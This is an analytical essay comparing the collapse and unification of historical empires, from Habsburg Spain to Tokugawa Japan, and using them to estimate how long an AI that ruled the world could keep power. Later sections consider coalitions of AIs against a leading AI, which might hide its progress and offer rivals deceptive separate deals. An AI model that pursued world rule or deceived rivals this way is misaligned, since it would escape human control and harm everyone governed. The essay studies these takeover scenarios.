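The historian Paul Kennedy argued in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987) that a leading state takes on commitments while it is rich and has to keep meeting them after its rivals have caught up. Money spent on armies can't go into trade and industry, so the state falls further behind and its commitments become harder to afford. Kennedy called this imperial overstretch, and Habsburg Spain was one of his main examples.

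By 1519 Charles V had inherited Spain, the Netherlands, Austria and much of Italy, and had become Holy Roman Emperor. France fought him for Italy, the Ottomans threatened Austria and the Mediterranean, and Protestant princes resisted him in Germany. In 1555 and 1556 he abdicated and divided his lands. His son, Philip II, received Spain, the Netherlands, the Italian possessions and the Americas.

Philip had silver from the Americas and heavy taxes from Castile, but his wars cost more than both together, and he defaulted on his debts in 1557, 1560, 1575 and 1596. The 1575 default left his army unpaid in the Netherlands, where it was fighting a revolt. In 1576 the soldiers, many of whom had marched about 1,000 kilometres from Italy, mutinied and sacked Antwerp, the richest city in the region. Provinces that had stayed loyal then joined the revolt, so Spain had to reconquer more territory with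 less money.

In the 1620s the chief minister, Olivares, tried to make Spain's other kingdoms carry more of the burden that had fallen on Castile. Catalonia and Portugal revolted in 1640, during a war with France. Portugal regained its independence, the Dutch won recognition of theirs in 1648, and by the peace of 1659 France was clearly the stronger power.

This fits Kennedy's argument well as an account of how Spain lost its dominance in Europe, but the argument does less to explain the end of the empire. On Taagepera's maps, Spanish territory grew from 7.1 million square kilometres in 1640 to 13.7 million in 1780, as Spain advanced inland in the Americas. The empire therefore reached its largest size more than a century after the wars that supposedly exhausted it. It shrank to 0.9 million square kilometres only between 1810 and 1830, after Napoleon had invaded Spain.

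Most of Spain's costs also came from foreign enemies, and even the Dutch rebels had English and French help. *Messy versus Tidy* (Dublin Review of Books, 2026) notes that Kennedy's mechanism mainly involves states preying on other states. A world ruler might still face an expensive revolt, but there would be no foreign state to fund the rebels.

### The Mongols after 1259

The Mongols had no fixed rule of succession. An assembly of princes and commanders chose each great khan from among Genghis Khan's descendants. The choice took about five years after the great khan died in 1241, and three after his successor died in 1248. The empire held together through both gaps but broke apart after the next great khan, Möngke, fell ill and died on campaign in China in August 1259.

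Möngke's brother Hulagu had recently taken Baghdad and was invading Syria. He withdrew with most of his army, and the Mamluks of Egypt defeated the force he left behind. Another brother, Kublai, was fighting in China, and the youngest, Ariq Böke, held the capital, Karakorum, in Mongolia. In 1260 supporters of Kublai and Ariq Böke held rival assemblies, and each assembly proclaimed its own candidate great khan.

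Karakorum depended on grain from China, so Kublai cut off the supply. Ariq Böke sent a prince named Alghu to secure food and taxes from Central Asia, but Alghu kept them for himself and changed sides. Ariq Böke surrendered in 1264. By then Hulagu was at war with his cousin Berke, who ruled the western steppe and had allied with the Mamluks. Kublai had won the title of great khan, but he couldn't make the western branches of the family obey him.

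The succession dispute split the Mongol Empire because each branch already had its own territory, army and taxes, and could manage without a great khan. If all the soldiers and revenue had been in one place, the winner of the civil war would probably have taken control of the whole empire, as often happened in China.

The case also shows how much an empire's recorded lifespan depends on the date chosen for its break-up. Taagepera chooses 1310, after a last formal reunification, although he notes that the western parts had been autonomous since 1260. On his dates, the empire spent about 85 years above half its maximum size, but dating the break-up to 1260 reduces that to about 40 years.

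The Carolingian empire, which covered much of western Europe, broke up mainly because Frankish kings customarily divided their lands among their sons. In 806 Charlemagne planned to divide the empire among his three sons, but two of them died before he did, so in 814 all of it passed to the third, Louis the Pious. When Louis died in 840 he had three living sons, who fought each other and then divided the empire at Verdun in 843. The territory was no larger than it had been in 814, but there were now three heirs instead of one. By Taagepera's measure, the largest piece covered 0.35 million square kilometres, compared with 1.2 million for the whole empire in 814.

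### The governors of the Abbasid caliphs

The Abbasid family took over the Islamic caliphate in 750, when it stretched from Spain to the Indus. A prince of the defeated dynasty seized Spain in 756. In 800 the caliph Harun al-Rashid allowed Ibrahim ibn al-Aghlab, his governor in what is now Tunisia, to pass the post on to his heirs in return for a yearly payment. This indirect rule saved the caliph money on a troublesome province, but he no longer chose its governor.

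In 821 another caliph, al-Ma'mun, sent a general called Tahir to govern Khurasan, in the north-east. The next year Tahir left the caliph's name out of the Friday prayer, which was close to a declaration of independence. He died almost immediately, yet al-Ma'mun let one of Tahir's sons succeed him. After 868 Ahmad ibn Tulun, the governor of Egypt, got control of the province's taxes and used them to raise his own army.

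On Taagepera's maps, the area the caliphs controlled fell from 11.1 million square kilometres in 750 to 8.3 million in 800, 4.6 million in 847 and 1 million in 900. In 900, the rulers of about 5 million more square kilometres still nominally accepted the caliph's authority.

Spain and North Africa were among the provinces farthest from Baghdad, which helps to explain why they left first. But distance doesn't explain the timing, since messages travelled no more slowly in 850 than in 720, when earlier caliphs controlled the same provinces from Damascus.

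Trouble at the centre better explains the timing. From the 830s the caliphs relied heavily on Turkish slave soldiers, and in 861 some of them murdered the caliph al-Mutawakkil in his own palace. Four more caliphs ruled over the next nine years, and most of their reigns ended violently. During the fighting in the capital, governors kept the taxes they collected, so the caliph had less money to pay his soldiers, who then had more reason to rebel.

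A caliph's army retook Egypt in 905, so the decline could be reversed. But in 945 the Buyids, a family of soldiers from northern Iran, occupied Baghdad and left the caliph with little more than his title. Distant governors had taken most of the territory, but the caliph's own guards did the most to destroy his power.

### Rome and the rising cost of solving problems

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued that societies solve problems by adding soldiers, officials, laws and specialists, and that each addition eventually achieves less than the one before, because people tend to try the cheap and effective measures first. In the end the state spends so much maintaining what it has that it keeps no reserve for a crisis. Some taxpayers may also decide they would be better off without the state.

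In Tainter's account, Rome's early conquests more than paid for themselves. The treasure it took from Macedonia in 167 BC allowed it to stop taxing its own citizens. But Rome had to keep paying garrisons every year after the plunder from a conquest was spent. By the time of Augustus, the first emperor, Rome had conquered most of the rich neighbours within reach. Those that remained were mostly poor, like the German tribes, or strong, like Parthia. The emperors had to fund the state mainly from annual taxes on farming, with little to spare.

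When a war or a plague came, Roman emperors often made their silver go further by putting less of it in each coin. The main silver coin was nearly pure under Augustus. By the late 260s, after decades of invasion and civil war, it contained less than 5% silver. Diocletian, who became emperor in 284, restored order with a bigger army, about twice as many provinces and a more thorough tax system. Tainter thinks he saved the empire by using up its remaining resources. Some farmers abandoned land on which they couldn't pay the tax, so fewer people had to support a larger state. Invaders took the western provinces in the fifth century, and some of the inhabitants preferred them to the Roman tax collectors.

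The main problem with blaming rising costs for the fall of the western Roman Empire is that the eastern half had much the same army, laws and taxes, and lasted nearly a thousand years longer. The East was richer and its heartland was harder to invade. Rising costs may have left the West too weak to survive blows that the East could absorb, but they would then be only part of the cause.

Tainter's argument also concerns the return on each additional measure. A state, like the ruler of fifteen provinces, can lose money on its newest officials and still have a surplus overall. It is in danger only if it keeps adding officials until the surplus is gone, or if a crisis comes when the surplus is small.

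### Kemp's Goliaths

In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Luke Kemp, who compiled MOROS, draws on a wider set of cases, from prehistoric settlements to modern states. He uses "Goliath" to mean a society in which some people dominate others by force. According to the Dublin Review of Books, Kemp thinks Goliaths arise where there are resources worth looting, such as stored grain, where a few people can monopolise the best weapons, and where everyone else finds it hard to leave.

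Kemp argues that power attracts more power. In an interview with The Great Simplification (2025), he described settlements that started out equal, became more unequal and hierarchical, and often grew unstable once inequality was high. According to the Fairness Foundation's *Cursed by inequality*, he sees growing inequality behind every major collapse because it weakens a society's ability to withstand shocks.

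States lasted 326 years on average and the largest states 155, according to Kemp's figures as quoted by Kirkus Reviews. This is the most direct statistical evidence that size shortens a state's life. Taagepera found no such effect among large polities, but this does not necessarily contradict Kemp, who compares the largest states with states in general. Even if Kemp's figures are right, size may not be the cause. Many of the largest empires grew by rapid conquest, and in Taagepera's data, polities that grew quickly tended to be shorter-lived.

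The economist Paul Seabright, reviewing Kemp's book in the Dublin Review of Books, finds several contradictions in it. Kemp holds that people are naturally peaceful and need training before they will kill. Seabright replies that this ignores a great deal of research and fits badly with Kemp's own evidence of rulers and soldiers who used violence freely and often with enthusiasm. He also objects that Kemp says corruption grows over time, but then says premodern states offered more opportunities for it. This objection is weaker, because a state may become more corrupt as it ages even if modern states are less corrupt than ancient ones.

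The criticism about violence affects Kemp's account of how states arise more than his account of how they fall. A bigger problem for his theory of collapse is that he says power tends to concentrate everywhere. If inequality also rises in states that last for centuries, finding it in a state that collapsed doesn't explain why that state fell when it did.

### Rulers without rivals, heirs or slow messages

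Seabright also warns that people find stories about the past convincing, though historians can seldom run experiments to check them. A world ruled by an AI is especially hard to judge from such stories, because the empires of Spain, the Mongols, the Carolingians, the Abbasids and Rome all had outside rivals, mortal rulers and slow communication. None of them covered the world, and even the British Empire at its peak in 1920 held only about 27% of the land outside Antarctica.

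Adding more empires to the list wouldn't show how long an immortal ruler would stay in power, because every ruler in the data was mortal. But empires did differ in how many rivals they had, how often their rulers changed and how fast their messages travelled, so the record provides some evidence about the effects of each.

The typical duration of empires stayed the same for 5,000 years while rulers acquired relay riders, ocean-going ships and the telegraph, which suggests that slow messages were not essential to collapse. Taagepera thinks relay stations helped Persia govern a much larger area than any earlier state, so faster messages may have made empires larger without making them last longer. France had telephones and aircraft when its territory fell from 10.6 million square kilometres in 1955 to 0.7 million in 1962.

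Mortality probably mattered more. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg found in *Here today, gone tomorrow* that half of Chinese emperors' reigns between 221 BC and AD 1911 ended within ten years. At that rate, a state that lasted two centuries would go through about fourteen successions, any of which might turn into a civil war. But old age can't have ended all these reigns. If most emperors had grown old and died, one would expect a reign to become more likely to end the longer it lasted, but that didn't happen. A ruler who didn't age would still face the other dangers that ended reigns.

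How much a world ruler would gain from having no rivals depends partly on whether states weaken with age, which is disputed. Ciliberti argues that an empire's risk of collapse stays constant because it has to keep adapting to competing neighbours, however long it has survived. If he is right, a world ruler would escape much of the danger. Scheffer and colleagues think states lose resilience from within. One of them, the archaeologist Tim Kohler, argues in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* that droughts and other catastrophes are often just triggers, and that their effect depends on what is happening inside the society. If states do weaken from within, a lack of rivals would help less. Wand's analysis suggests that the available data can't settle the question.

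*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, which simulates the Old World, supports the idea that the largest empires collapse from within. Other states annexed most of the simulated states, but the very largest had few rivals strong enough to invade them, and all of these collapsed from internal causes. This result is largely built into the model, which assumes that the elite of any farming state grows until there are too few good positions for its members. An AI that governed through copies of itself would not have this surplus elite.

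Of the five explanations, overstretch would apply least to rule by AI, because it depends heavily on rivals. Disputed succession requires a ruler who dies and heirs with separate ambitions and armies. An AI ruling for itself might avoid it, but a person who ruled through AI would still have heirs. The Abbasids' problem could affect any AI whose subordinates had their own aims, and instant communication would not have stopped al-Mutawakkil's guards from killing him. Kemp's argument about inequality would apply only if the AI depended on people who could rebel or leave.

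Tainter's argument about diminishing returns would apply best to a machine ruler, since a machine would also use its cheapest and most effective solutions first. But it is hard to show that diminishing returns were enough to destroy Rome, and many of the problems Rome spent its money on were invasions and civil wars. A ruler with no rivals and loyal servants would have fewer problems to solve.

Even if an AI faced the same risk of ending as past empires, it could rule for a long time. If that risk were constant and matched Arbesman's average lifespan of 220 years, the AI would have a 96% chance of lasting ten years, 63% of lasting a century and 1% of lasting a thousand years. With Kemp's average of 155 years for the largest states, the chances would be 94%, 52% and 0.2%. So although the record of empires gives reason to doubt that any ruler could keep the world forever, it gives little reason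 to expect one to lose it quickly.

These calculations assume that the risks to an AI's rule would build up in calendar years, as an empire's did. Heirs grow up and harvests come in at the same pace under any ruler, but errors in an AI's copies, or disputes among them, might build up in proportion to how fast the copies think. If the copies thought a thousand times faster than people, they would go through 220 years of experience in about 80 days.

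## Unifications that lasted: imperial China and Tokugawa Japan

Some states unified by conquest have lasted far longer than the average empire, or have reunited after breaking apart. According to *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018), one government ruled all the land between the Mongolian steppe and the South China Sea for 1,008 of the first 1,800 years AD. The Tokugawa family ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868. Before unification, both countries were divided into many warring states.

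### How Qin defeated six rivals

For more than three centuries, no state in ancient China conquered all the others. The political scientist Victoria Hui, in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004), describes how Chu, Qi, Jin, Wu and Wei each gained the lead and then lost it because of hostile alliances, overexpansion or quarrels at home. By 221 BC, Qin, a state on the western edge, had conquered all its remaining rivals.

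Qin had been one of the weaker powers. From 356 BC it adopted reforms that other states had tried, but more thoroughly. It gave land to every registered man and taxed away almost everything he produced beyond what he needed to live. It introduced universal conscription and rewarded victorious soldiers with land, honours and servants. Officials rose by merit instead of birth, and the government extended its reach down to single households. In the three centuries before the reforms, Qin started 11 of the 161 wars that involved a great power. Afterwards it started 51 of 95, and won 47 of those 51.

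The other six states could have combined against Qin, but alliances responded to its attacks only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances, and the other three beat Qin without crippling it. Meanwhile, the six fought one another in 27 wars. They wanted each other's land, and for a long time it wasn't obvious that Qin was the main danger. Qi was at least as strong as Qin until 284 BC, when an alliance that Qin had encouraged crushed Qi. By 257 BC Qin held about half the territory, and in Hui's estimate the other six together were no longer its equal.

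Qin also cheated. In 312 BC it offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory if he would abandon his alliance with Qi, then handed over six. The king attacked Qin in a rage and lost. In 247 BC an alliance under a single commander, a general from Wei, drove Qin's army back. Qin bribed officials at the Wei court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne, and his king dismissed him. Hui doubts that Qin could have won without such tricks. This is hard to judge because many of the stories come from Sima Qian, who wrote over a century later under the dynasty that replaced Qin.

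Distance and the cost of occupation slowed Qin less than one might expect. Qin took nearby land first and used it as a base for the next campaign. It also killed defeated soldiers in huge numbers, so its rivals couldn't rebuild their armies. When it finally annexed whole states, they already had tax registers and local officials, so Qin could turn them into its own counties.

### Why Qin fell and the Han lasted

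The united Qin empire lasted only fifteen years. Hui argues that the First Emperor kept expanding on several frontiers after conquering his last rival. His subjects owed so much tax, labour and military service that they had little more to lose by rebelling.

Qin's First Emperor died in 210 BC. Two of his courtiers are said to have forged an order telling his eldest son to kill himself, so that a younger son could inherit. The next year, rain delayed a group of conscripts on their way to a frontier garrison, and they rebelled. The historian Sima Qian says they faced death for arriving late. He may have exaggerated, because under Qin laws that archaeologists found in 1975, the heaviest penalty for lateness for labour service was a fine, though the rules for soldiers could have been harsher. The revolt spread, the old states reappeared, and the dynasty ended in 206 BC. Foreigners played only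 a small part, by keeping some of Qin's troops busy in the north.

One of the rebels, a minor local official named Liu Bang, defeated the others by 202 BC and founded the Han dynasty. The Han kept the title of emperor, the counties, the household registers and much of Qin's law. But they cut the land tax, eventually to a thirtieth of the harvest, and at first they ruled only the western part of the empire directly. Liu Bang gave most of the east to kings who had their own governments, and by the end of his reign nearly all of these kings were his relatives.

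This indirect rule meant the Han didn't have to control the whole country at once, but the kings became dangerous. Seven of them rebelled in 154 BC, and the emperor's army took about three months to defeat them. The court then began appointing the kings' officials. From 127 BC it had each king's land divided among all his sons, so the kingdoms shrank with every generation. A census of the empire in AD 2 counted nearly 58 million people.

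The Han governed the land Qin had ruled, and more, for about four centuries, apart from a usurper's reign between AD 9 and 23. They had no faster means of communication than Qin, so the size of the territory can't have destroyed Qin. Qin's heavy demands on its subjects and the disputed succession are better explanations.

The Han also fell from within. After a great rebellion in AD 184, the court let governors and generals raise their own armies, and in 220 the son of one general took the throne. China split into three states, Wei, Shu and Wu. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, a study of systems with three great powers, argues that when one of the three suddenly weakens, the other two have a strong incentive to race to seize what they can from it. When Wei conquered Shu in 263, Wu tried to seize part of Shu's territory, though the two had been allies. Wei's successor, the Jin dynasty, conquered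 Wu in 280.

Outsiders mattered more later. Steppe peoples took northern China in the fourth century, and the country stayed divided until 589. But the Mongols and the Manchus each conquered all of China and governed it as one state.

### How the Tokugawa controlled 260 lords

Tokugawa Ieyasu defeated a coalition of rival Japanese lords in 1600 and became shogun, or military ruler, three years later. He confiscated the land of around 90 lords and moved others to places where they threatened him less. His family and its direct retainers eventually held land producing roughly a quarter of the country's rice. Some 260 lords held the rest. They kept their own soldiers and courts, collected their own taxes, and paid the shogun no regular tax.

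Part of the system dated from Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who had united Japan before Ieyasu. In 1588 he ordered a "sword hunt", in which officials collected weapons from farmers. He told the farmers that the metal would be made into nails and bolts for a giant Buddha. He later forbade warriors to become farmers or townsmen. Most warriors came to live in castle towns on a salary from their lord, so they had no land from which to start a revolt.

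The Tokugawa kept these rules and added others for the lords. From 1615 a lord could generally have only one castle, and he needed permission to repair it or to arrange a marriage with another lord's family. In 1635 the shogun made alternate attendance compulsory, which meant that lords had to spend every other year in Edo, now Tokyo, while their wives and heirs lived there permanently as hostages. Guards on the main roads checked for guns being brought into Edo and women leaving it. Running two households and travelling between them with hundreds of followers also used money that a lord might have spent on an army.

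The shogunate controlled foreign contact too. It banned Japanese people from travelling abroad in 1635, expelled the Portuguese in 1639 and confined European trade to a few Dutch merchants at Nagasaki. It feared Christianity, but these restrictions also made it harder for lords in western Japan to get rich from trade, buy foreign guns or find an ally overseas.

These rules let the shogun dominate the lords with very little administration. He didn't need to know how a distant domain grew its rice, as long as its lord couldn't arm himself or plot with his neighbours. Together the lords had far more land and men than he did, but the rules worked because they made it hard for the lords to act together.

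Outsiders played a much larger part in ending this system than in the fall of Qin. Four American warships arrived in 1853, and the shogunate soon signed unpopular treaties with foreign powers. In 1862 it relaxed alternate attendance and let the hostages go home, partly so that lords could spend more on coastal defence. Satsuma and Chōshū, two domains that had been on the losing side in 1600, bought modern guns through foreign merchants, made a secret alliance in 1866, and overthrew the shogunate in 1868. A coalition of lords therefore formed against the strongest power, but only after more than 250 years and foreign intervention. Historians disagree about how long the shogunate, which was short of money by then, would have lasted if the ships had not come.

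### Why China reunited and Europe did not

China reunified several times after breaking up, while nobody restored the Roman Empire in western Europe. Ko and colleagues explain this by the direction of outside threats. China's worst enemies were nomads from the steppe to the north, and small states had trouble paying for a defence against them. Southern regions also had reason to contribute, because even Guangzhou, in the far south, is almost as close to the steppe as Vienna is. Europe faced attacks from Scandinavia, Central Asia, the Middle East and North Africa, and several states could deal with these better than an empire ruled from one distant capital.

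Ko and colleagues estimate that each additional nomadic attack per decade raised the long-run probability that China was united by 6.3 to 8.3 percentage points. China suffered 2.5 attacks per decade on average, so the total effect would be a substantial 16 to 21 points, but that leaves much of China's unity unexplained. The theory also explains the first unification less well. The northern states had already fought nomads and built walls against them, but the nomads formed their first great confederation only around 209 BC, after Qin had finished its conquests.

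If the theory is right, fear of a common enemy helped to hold China together, and a world ruler couldn't rely on that.

Another explanation is that mountains and seas kept Europe politically divided. Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* that the location of mountains matters more than their extent. China is more mountainous than Europe, with about a third of its traditional farming region above 1,000 metres, compared with about 6% of Europe. But most of China's mountains lie to the south and west of one large northern plain, whereas the Alps and Pyrenees separate several fertile regions of similar size.

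They tested this with a simulation that divides the land into hexagons about a day's walk across from centre to edge. Western Europe has 1,285 of them and China 1,415. Each hexagon starts as an independent state, and fertile ones get into more wars. If state *i* fights state *j* over a hexagon, its chance of winning is:

p = Yi/((Yi + Yj)(1 + r))

Here *Y* is the total productivity of all the land a state holds, and *r* measures how much rough ground or extreme temperatures hinder the fighting. Suppose one state has a productivity of 30 and the other 10. On easy ground, where *r* is zero, the larger state wins 75% of the time and the smaller one 25%. If *r* is 2, the larger state wins 25% of the time and the smaller one 8%, and the other two-thirds of wars change nothing. The winner takes only the disputed hexagon, but gaining it makes that state more likely to win its next war. Border hexagons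 can also break away.

In the simulations, China tended to unite and Europe to stay divided. Differences in either terrain or land fertility were enough to produce this gap, which disappeared only when the researchers removed both. Because wars are partly random, geography made Chinese unity more likely but did not guarantee it.

The baseline model has no alliances, and its states differ only in the land they hold, so it can't show whether a good coalition would have stopped Qin or whether better government would have united Europe. Hui thinks government mattered a great deal. When early modern European kings wanted larger armies, they hired mercenaries, borrowed money and sold public offices, all of which weakened them later. France abandoned these methods after its revolution and nearly conquered the continent under Napoleon. But he depended on allies for half of the 600,000 men he led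 against Russia in 1812. Qin raised as many men from its own population to fight Chu, although France alone probably had more people than all the Chinese states of Qin's time combined.

The historian Walter Scheidel also stresses taxation in *Escape from Rome* (2019), along with geography and the steppe. The Germanic kings who took over Rome's western provinces gave land to their soldiers and let the Roman tax system decay. Their successors had to bargain with nobles who had their own armies. Invaders who took over northern China kept counting and taxing households, or soon resumed doing so, and a northern state could eventually afford to conquer the south.

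These explanations are compatible, and historians can't rerun the past to find out how much each contributed. Geography is the least relevant to an AI, because mountains hardly slow aircraft or messages. Taxation might matter, but only to an AI that still relied on human workers.

### Do rivals combine against the strongest?

Balance-of-power theory implies that Qin should have failed. In its best-known version, by the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, states want to survive, so they strengthen themselves and form alliances against anyone who threatens to dominate them all. Most of the evidence for the theory comes from modern Europe, where coalitions defeated Napoleon and Hitler.

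*The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collects eight case studies from elsewhere, covering seven systems of states: the Middle East in Assyrian times, Greece and Persia, the Mediterranean during Rome's rise, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas before and after Columbus, and early modern East Asia. In these systems, one power came to dominate "over and over again".

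Kaufman and colleagues give several reasons why resistance to a rising power fails. An alliance protects all its members, so each would rather let the others do the fighting. States close to the rising power may submit to avoid destruction, and those farther away may join it for a share of the gains. Nobody can be sure which of several ambitious states will become the most dangerous. Copying the rising power's reforms would help, but powerful people inside each state stand to lose from them.

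Nexon reviewed four books on the subject in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009) and likewise concluded that they give strong grounds against treating a balance of power as the normal condition of international relations. He added in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), on the blog Duck of Minerva, that a weaker version of the theory might survive, in which competition pushes states to resist a leading state but doesn't ensure that they succeed.

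Seven systems are a small sample, and some are famous because they produced a great empire. Kaufman and colleagues also use a modest standard for domination, under which a power qualifies if it effectively controls the foreign policy of most other states in its system, even if those states govern themselves. The evidence is therefore much more about domination than administration.

As an empire grows, it meets peoples who were previously too far away to matter, and they may organise to resist it. In modern Europe, Russia and later the United States joined the contest from its edges and helped stop the strongest power. An AI that already had rivals on every continent would face no such newcomers unless someone built another AI.

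### Coalitions of AIs

Several AIs of similar strength might be better at forming a coalition than the kings of ancient China were. They could talk to one another instantly, and each could work out that a leader who absorbed one rival would be stronger against the next. Similarly, in multiplayer strategy games such as Civilization, a player with more cities can build more soldiers and take still more cities, but the other players see this coming and often join forces against whoever is ahead. Even if the leading AI could beat any single rival, it might lose to three of them at once.

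Whether a coalition would be strong enough depends on how fast the AIs improve. Suppose there are four, one of which is three months ahead, and all of them double in strength at the same rate. If doubling takes six months, the leader is about 1.4 times as strong as each rival, and the other three together have about twice its strength. If doubling takes one month, the leader is eight times as strong as each, and the other three together have less than half its strength. In general, the others can match the leader only if their number is at least:

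2^(lead/doubling time)

This assumes that a coalition is as strong as the sum of its members, which overstates its strength, because the members have to coordinate and the leader doesn't. But if improvement slows at high levels of ability, the leader's advantage shrinks and a balance of power could last a long time.

Rivals can also unite against a leader more easily in a strategy game, because players usually care only about winning and can often see who is ahead. An AI project could hide its progress more easily than Qin could hide an army, and the leader could offer each rival a separate deal, as Qin did with Chu. AIs that wanted things other than power might accept. For instance, an AI that mainly wanted to be left alone might settle for a guarantee of safety and find out too late that it was worthless.

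If the AIs stopped the leader, they might agree on how to divide the world and set up a joint authority to enforce the agreement. That authority would be a singleton under Bostrom's definition. They could also quarrel, and one of them might then get further than the leader they had stopped, as Qin did after the alliance against Qi.

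## The growth of the largest states and forecasts of a world state

Ancient China went from many states to one, and some scholars think the whole world is slowly doing the same. Over the past 5,000 years, the largest states of each era have tended to be larger than those before them, so states have repeatedly overcome whatever limited their size. If that continues, one state will eventually cover the Earth.

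### Five thousand years of larger empires

*Size and Duration of Empires* (Taagepera 1978) lists the largest empires at regular intervals from 3000 BC. The table combines that list with Taagepera's later figures. For comparison, the Earth has 133 million square kilometres of land outside Antarctica.

| Date | Largest state | Area (million km²) | Share of land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2800 BC | Egypt | 0.25 | 0.2% |
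| 1450 BC | Egypt | 1.0 | 0.8% |
| 500 BC | Persia | 5.5 | 4% |
| AD 100 | Han China | 6.5 | 5% |
| 750 | Islamic caliphate | 11 | 8% |
| 1200 | Jurchen state in northern China | 2.3 | 2% |
| 1309 | Mongol Empire | 24 | 18% |
| 1920 | British Empire | 35.5 | 27% |
| Since 1991 | Russia | 17 | 13% |

The record size for a state kept rising, but there were long setbacks. In 1200, the largest state was less than half the size Persia had been 1,700 years earlier.

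Taagepera divides this growth into three phases. From about 2850 to 700 BC, no empire exceeded 1.3 million square kilometres. A circle of that area has a radius of about 650 kilometres, which a messenger on horseback could cover in about a week. Taagepera thinks early kings had no reliable way to give a governor power and later take it back, so governors beyond that range tended to become independent. The second phase began when the Medes and Persians learned to control provincial governors and, later, to send messages by relay. From 500 BC to AD 1600, the largest empire always covered at least 2.3 million square kilometres.

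Taagepera is less sure that there was a third phase, beginning around 1600. European states conquered much of the world while they had better technology, and lost most of that territory as other peoples caught up. But the telegraph and aircraft may have made it easier to hold large states together.

Book and Sword's *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera's Lists of Largest Empires* (2020) warns that a researcher can easily overlook an empire the size of Pakistan, and that the English-language sources of the 1970s were very Eurocentric. Taagepera expected omissions, as well as errors of about 10% in the areas. Mistakes of this size hardly affect a trend in which the record area rose more than a hundredfold.

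The largest state's area tells us nothing about how the rest of the world is divided. Taagepera therefore also calculates an effective number of states. If *A* is all the land and *Aᵢ* is the area of each state, the effective number is:

N = A²/ΣAᵢ²

If four states hold 45%, 29%, 21% and 5% of the land, their effective number is 3. Very small states hardly affect this number, and it equals 1 only if one state has all the land. Taagepera roughly estimates that the effective number may have been as high as a million before the first states formed. It was around 600 at the height of the Persian Empire and 9 in 1925.

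### Forecasts from 2200 to 5000

The sociologist Hornell Hart suggested in 1931 that the record area of land empires might follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches a ceiling. In 1978 Taagepera fitted such a curve to the combined area of the three largest empires. The curve projected that they would hold 75% of the world's land by AD 3000 and that a single world state would come later still.

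Others predicted a world state much sooner. In 1967 the anthropologist Raoul Naroll estimated a 50% chance of one by 2200. He assumed, among other things, that there would always be a state at least as large as the Soviet Union. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the largest remaining state, Russia, was nearly a quarter smaller. In 1973 Marano assumed that the largest empire's area grows by a constant percentage each year and calculated that it would cover the Earth by 3500.

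The anthropologist Robert Carneiro counted political units instead, and in 1978 projected that their number would fall to one around 2300. In his 2005 lecture *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, he estimated that there were about half a million units in 1500 BC, mostly independent villages, and 193 in 2005. If the number kept falling at the constant percentage rate that connects those two figures, it would not reach one until about 4350. Reaching one by 2300 would require a much faster decline. By 2005 Carneiro was saying only that a world state would take hundreds of years, or maybe thousands.

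In *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data* (2004), Peregrine, Ember and Ember examined 289 archaeological cases covering 12,000 years. They found that political integration had risen along a quadratic curve and concluded that a world state would probably appear by AD 5000.

*More People, Fewer States* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) uses several measures to project when a single state would govern the world. The effective number of states falls to one around the year 3700 when calculated from area, and around 5000 when calculated from population. A chapter of the book, *How Top States Have Become Larger*, projects 4400 from the largest state's area and 5300 from the most populous state's share of the world population. Taagepera and Nemčok settle on 4600 overall and think a world state is highly unlikely much before 3000, but they stress that projections are not predictions.

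| Forecast | What it extrapolates | World state |
|---|---|---|
| Naroll, 1967 | Size of past empires | 50% chance by 2200 |
| Marano, 1973 | Area of the largest empire | 3500 |
| Carneiro, 1978 | Number of political units | 2300 |
| Taagepera, 1997 | Effective number of states | 3800 by area, 4300 by population |
| Peregrine and colleagues, 2004 | Political integration in archaeological cases | By 5000 |
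| Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024 | Several measures combined | 4600 |

### How the date depends on the curve

A simple calculation shows why the forecasts differ so much. The record area rose from Persia's 5.5 million square kilometres in 500 BC to Britain's 35.5 million in 1920, which is 6.45 times as much in 2,419 years. To cover all the land, it would have to grow another 3.75 times. If it grows exponentially at the same rate, this will take:

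2,419 × ln(3.75)/ln(6.45) ≈ 1,710 years

A world state would then appear around 3600. The table shows what happens if we change one choice at a time.

| Change to the calculation | World state |
|---|---|
| None | 3600 |
| Start with Egypt in 2800 BC | 3200 |
| Start with the Mongols in 1309 | 4000 |
| End with Russia in 1991 | 6500 |
| Use a straight line | 9800 |
| Use an S-shaped curve with all land as its ceiling | Never, but 90% of the land by 5600 |

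Ending with Russia instead of Britain delays the forecast world state by almost 3,000 years. If we start with the Mongols and end with Russia, the largest state shrinks over time, so the trend never leads to a world state. The forecasts depend too much on the choice of start and end points to support anything more precise than Carneiro's "hundreds of years, maybe thousands".

Taagepera acknowledged in 1997 that nobody had yet worked out a quantitative mechanism for the trend toward larger states. Carneiro proposed an explanation of how the first states formed. In the Amazon forest, villagers who lost a war could move away and clear new land. In the narrow valleys of coastal Peru, bounded by desert, the losers had nowhere to go and had to submit, so villages merged into chiefdoms and chiefdoms into states. Nobody can move away from the Earth, so the same process might in principle continue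 until one state is left. But this would require conquest, since Carneiro said that societies never give up their sovereignty voluntarily, and he also said that invading a country is much easier than pacifying it.

### Growth in organisation rather than territory

Bostrom supports his singleton hypothesis with a broader trend, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and then to multinational organisations, regional alliances and global institutions. He writes that extrapolating this trend points to a singleton. He gives no date, and suggests that a catastrophe could speed up the process, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations.

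In *Will World Government Rot?* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson observes that particular functions of government have tended to move from local to regional, national and global scale. International bodies coordinate policy in more and more areas. Even without formal orders, governments follow similar policies on pandemics, finance, nuclear power and aviation, plausibly because policymakers now belong to one global community and don't like to stray far from its consensus.

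This trend can continue while the number of states rises, because a new country can join the same organisations as everyone else. But it is weak evidence for a singleton, because countries that agree on aviation rules have not given anyone the power to stop a war between them, and they can usually leave the agreement.

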